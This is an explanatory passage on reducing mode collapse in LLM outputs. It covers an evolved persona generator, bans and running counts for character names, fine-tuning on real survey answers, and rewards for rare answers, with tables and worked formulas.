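Paglieri and colleagues use a program, which they call a Persona Generator, to determine how personas differ. A user describes a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a model turns the description into a questionnaire with two or three axes, such as budget and diet. The program places each persona on these axes in the sketch stage of the two-stage method described earlier. One of their starting programs chose the positions with quasi-random numbers, which fill a space more evenly than ordinary random ones.

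They improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. In each round, a candidate program generated 25 personas per questionnaire, and Gemma 3 27B answered the questions as each persona. Six measures then scored the answers:

- the share of the possible range that the personas cover
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses them
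- the smallest distance between two personas
- the average distance between personas
- the size of the largest gap
- the divergence from an even spread

The search ran for 500 rounds over three days and made about 25 million calls to Gemma. The finished program takes little compute to run and also worked with two other models.

The table compares the best program with four alternatives. The first two columns of figures come from ten questionnaires that the search had not used. The last two compare 100 personas with 1,000 real people on the Big Five personality test, and a lower divergence is better.

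| Source of personas | Range covered | Enclosed volume | Real people covered | Divergence from real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 63% | 0.99 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US statistics | 0.73 | 0.24 | 52% | 3.00 |
| Program by Claude Opus 4.6, asked for high diversity | 0.65 | 0.18 | 54% | 2.16 |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 0.49 | 0.05 | 44% | 3.73 |
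| Names only | 0.44 | 0.02 | 28% | 5.03 |

The personality test result is the more informative one because the search did not optimise agreement with people. The test was not entirely new, though, since the model that wrote the training questionnaires had it as an example. The search never used the human answers. Three judge models rated between 93% and 99% of the evolved personas as realistic.

The gains also appeared in free text. Personas from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver badly damaged their car in a crash, while some of the evolved personas lost their temper.

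The program handles up to 100 personas at once, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest running it in a loop to get thousands. But 10,000 personas would take 100 independent runs, all trying to fill the same space, so each batch could be well spread and still repeat the others. An even spread also overrepresents rare kinds of people by design. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a user can resample the personas afterwards to match any target, but this requires knowing how common each kind of person really is.

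### Blocking the favourite answers

Forbidding a model's favourite answers seems the most direct remedy. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with character names, which are easy to count. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name. They split this chance between names given to at least 2% of a model's characters without any intervention and all other names.

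| Method | From favoured names | From other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewing agent that limits reuse | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Strict speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common names, others took their place. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The ban still cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 1.6%, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to about 61. The new common names added back only about a sixth of what the ban removed from the old ones. These figures show a milder effect than the researchers' conclusion that fixed lists merely displace the concentration.

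The ban backfired in one case, which the average does not show. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision chance rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

The ban also made names less realistic. The share found in official name registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce the concentration and may have slightly increased it.

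Speculative naming keeps a running count instead of a fixed list. The model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program gives every name a score s, which is its share of characters either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, whichever is higher. It adds up the scores in each set and selects set i with a probability proportional to

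pᵢ·exp(−λsᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model stated and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.75 and a score of 0.2, and the only alternative has 0.25 and a score of 0. With λ at 10, the first set's chance of selection falls from 75% to 29%. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name has a score below 0.02.

Even with λ at 0, which leaves only the placeholders and verbalized sampling, the collision chance fell by 89%. But without a memory, the remaining favourites persisted. In one Qwen model, Elara stayed the most common name throughout the run of 209 stories, given to 9% to 12% of the characters. The running count eliminated Elara, but Kaelen then became the most common name at 4% to 6%, so one favourite still displaced another on a smaller scale.

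Some of the strict version's lead comes from counting full names. About 40% of the names from speculative naming had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% normally, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne counted as different names. When the researchers counted only first names, the collision chance was 1.0%, just below the 1.1% for the reviewing agent. The method also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing, and its names repeat less often than those in human fiction, where common names recur.

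Changing the characters' names did little to vary the rest of the story. With λ at 10, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. All these stories had to include five given pictures or words, and removing that requirement made them more alike regardless of the names. In a small blind comparison, three readers showed no significant preference for strict speculative naming over no intervention.

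Training can also block words, with the same side effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a method, Final Token Preference Optimization, that suppresses overused phrases with about 90% effectiveness. In their own test, a Gemma model trained this way stopped using the names on its list, but other names became more common. When they banned the most common replacements too, Fitzwilliam became the most frequent name.

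Someone generating student profiles could keep a running count of hobbies or opening phrases. But names are unusually easy to handle because a program can replace one without changing the rest of the text. If the program changed a child's hobby from art to chess, the model would have to rewrite every sentence that depended on the hobby. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave such extensions to future work.

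### Training on people's answers

Retraining can change the distribution itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this by training four small models on real answers to three large surveys. As before, R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. R above 1 means too little variety, and R below 1 means too much, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

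Suppose 70% of a group answer yes to a question, 20% no and 10% don't know. Two people chosen at random then give the same answer with probability 0.54. If a model answers yes with probability 90%, no with 8% and don't know with 2%, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, so R, the model's match probability divided by the group's, is 1.5. If the model chooses evenly among the three answers, R is 0.6. Its answers are then more varied than the group's, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

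The training moved R towards 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Small amounts of data could move R further from 1. For Qwen3.5-2B, the one model that started close to the human level, the ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in training before recovering.

Over-dispersion also appeared in a second test, which compared the structure of computer programs written by the same four models with that of people's solutions to the same problems. Before training, the models' median ratios of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions brought all four ratios closer to 1.

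The paper explains why errors can go either way. Let pᵢ be the real share of answer i and bᵢ the average error in the model's probability for it over repeated training runs. Then the expected ratio is

1 + (V + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / Σ pᵢ²

where V is the total variance of the model's probabilities between runs. V and the squared errors always push the ratio up. The last sum is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. For the model that chooses evenly, V is 0, the squared errors add up to 0.21 and the last term is −0.41, which gives the ratio of 0.6.

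The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision chances is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the real distribution. So a model that learns the real distribution well enough must have the right amount of variety. But the guarantee is loose. A divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1, so R in the example could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2.

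As with temperature, retraining can produce the right amount of variety but the wrong share of each answer, so researchers have to check the shares separately. The improvement held up against respondents left out of the training. The bigger practical obstacle is the data, because anyone with thousands of real answers to a question has less need to simulate them. The method would be more valuable if training on some questions also corrected the variety of answers to others.

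### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also reward variety without a human target. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Diverse Preference Optimization, a 2025 method by Lanchantin and colleagues that selects preference pairs by rarity as well as quality. Training then favours good answers that the model rarely gives, which counteracts raters' preference for typical text.

A reward for rarity could overshoot, as the earlier formula for reward training shows. In that formula, typicality bias of strength α raised the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If a developer also rewards rarity by subtracting δ·ln p_ref(y) from the reward, the power becomes 1 + (α − δ)/β. This simplifies what any real method does. The table continues the example of three equally good student profiles, with α at twice β.

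| Reward for rarity (δ) | Power | Quiet | Sporty | Rebellious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 2β | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3β | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4β | −1 | 19% | 32% | 48% |

At 2β the reward cancels the bias and restores the reference model's shares. Above 2β, the population becomes too even, and eventually the rarest type becomes the most common. A score for diversity alone would be highest at 3β, whatever the real school is like.

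Two methods from autumn 2026 instead train a model to vary on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each call up a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the prompt collection of that name, also lets users control which of several correct modes the model samples. In mathematics and programming, it preserved variety through later reinforcement learning, while models that started from standard fine-tuning lost it. Such control would let a builder assign modes to profiles in chosen proportions, much as quotas assign grades. But success on mathematics doesn't show that the modes would correspond to different kinds of people.
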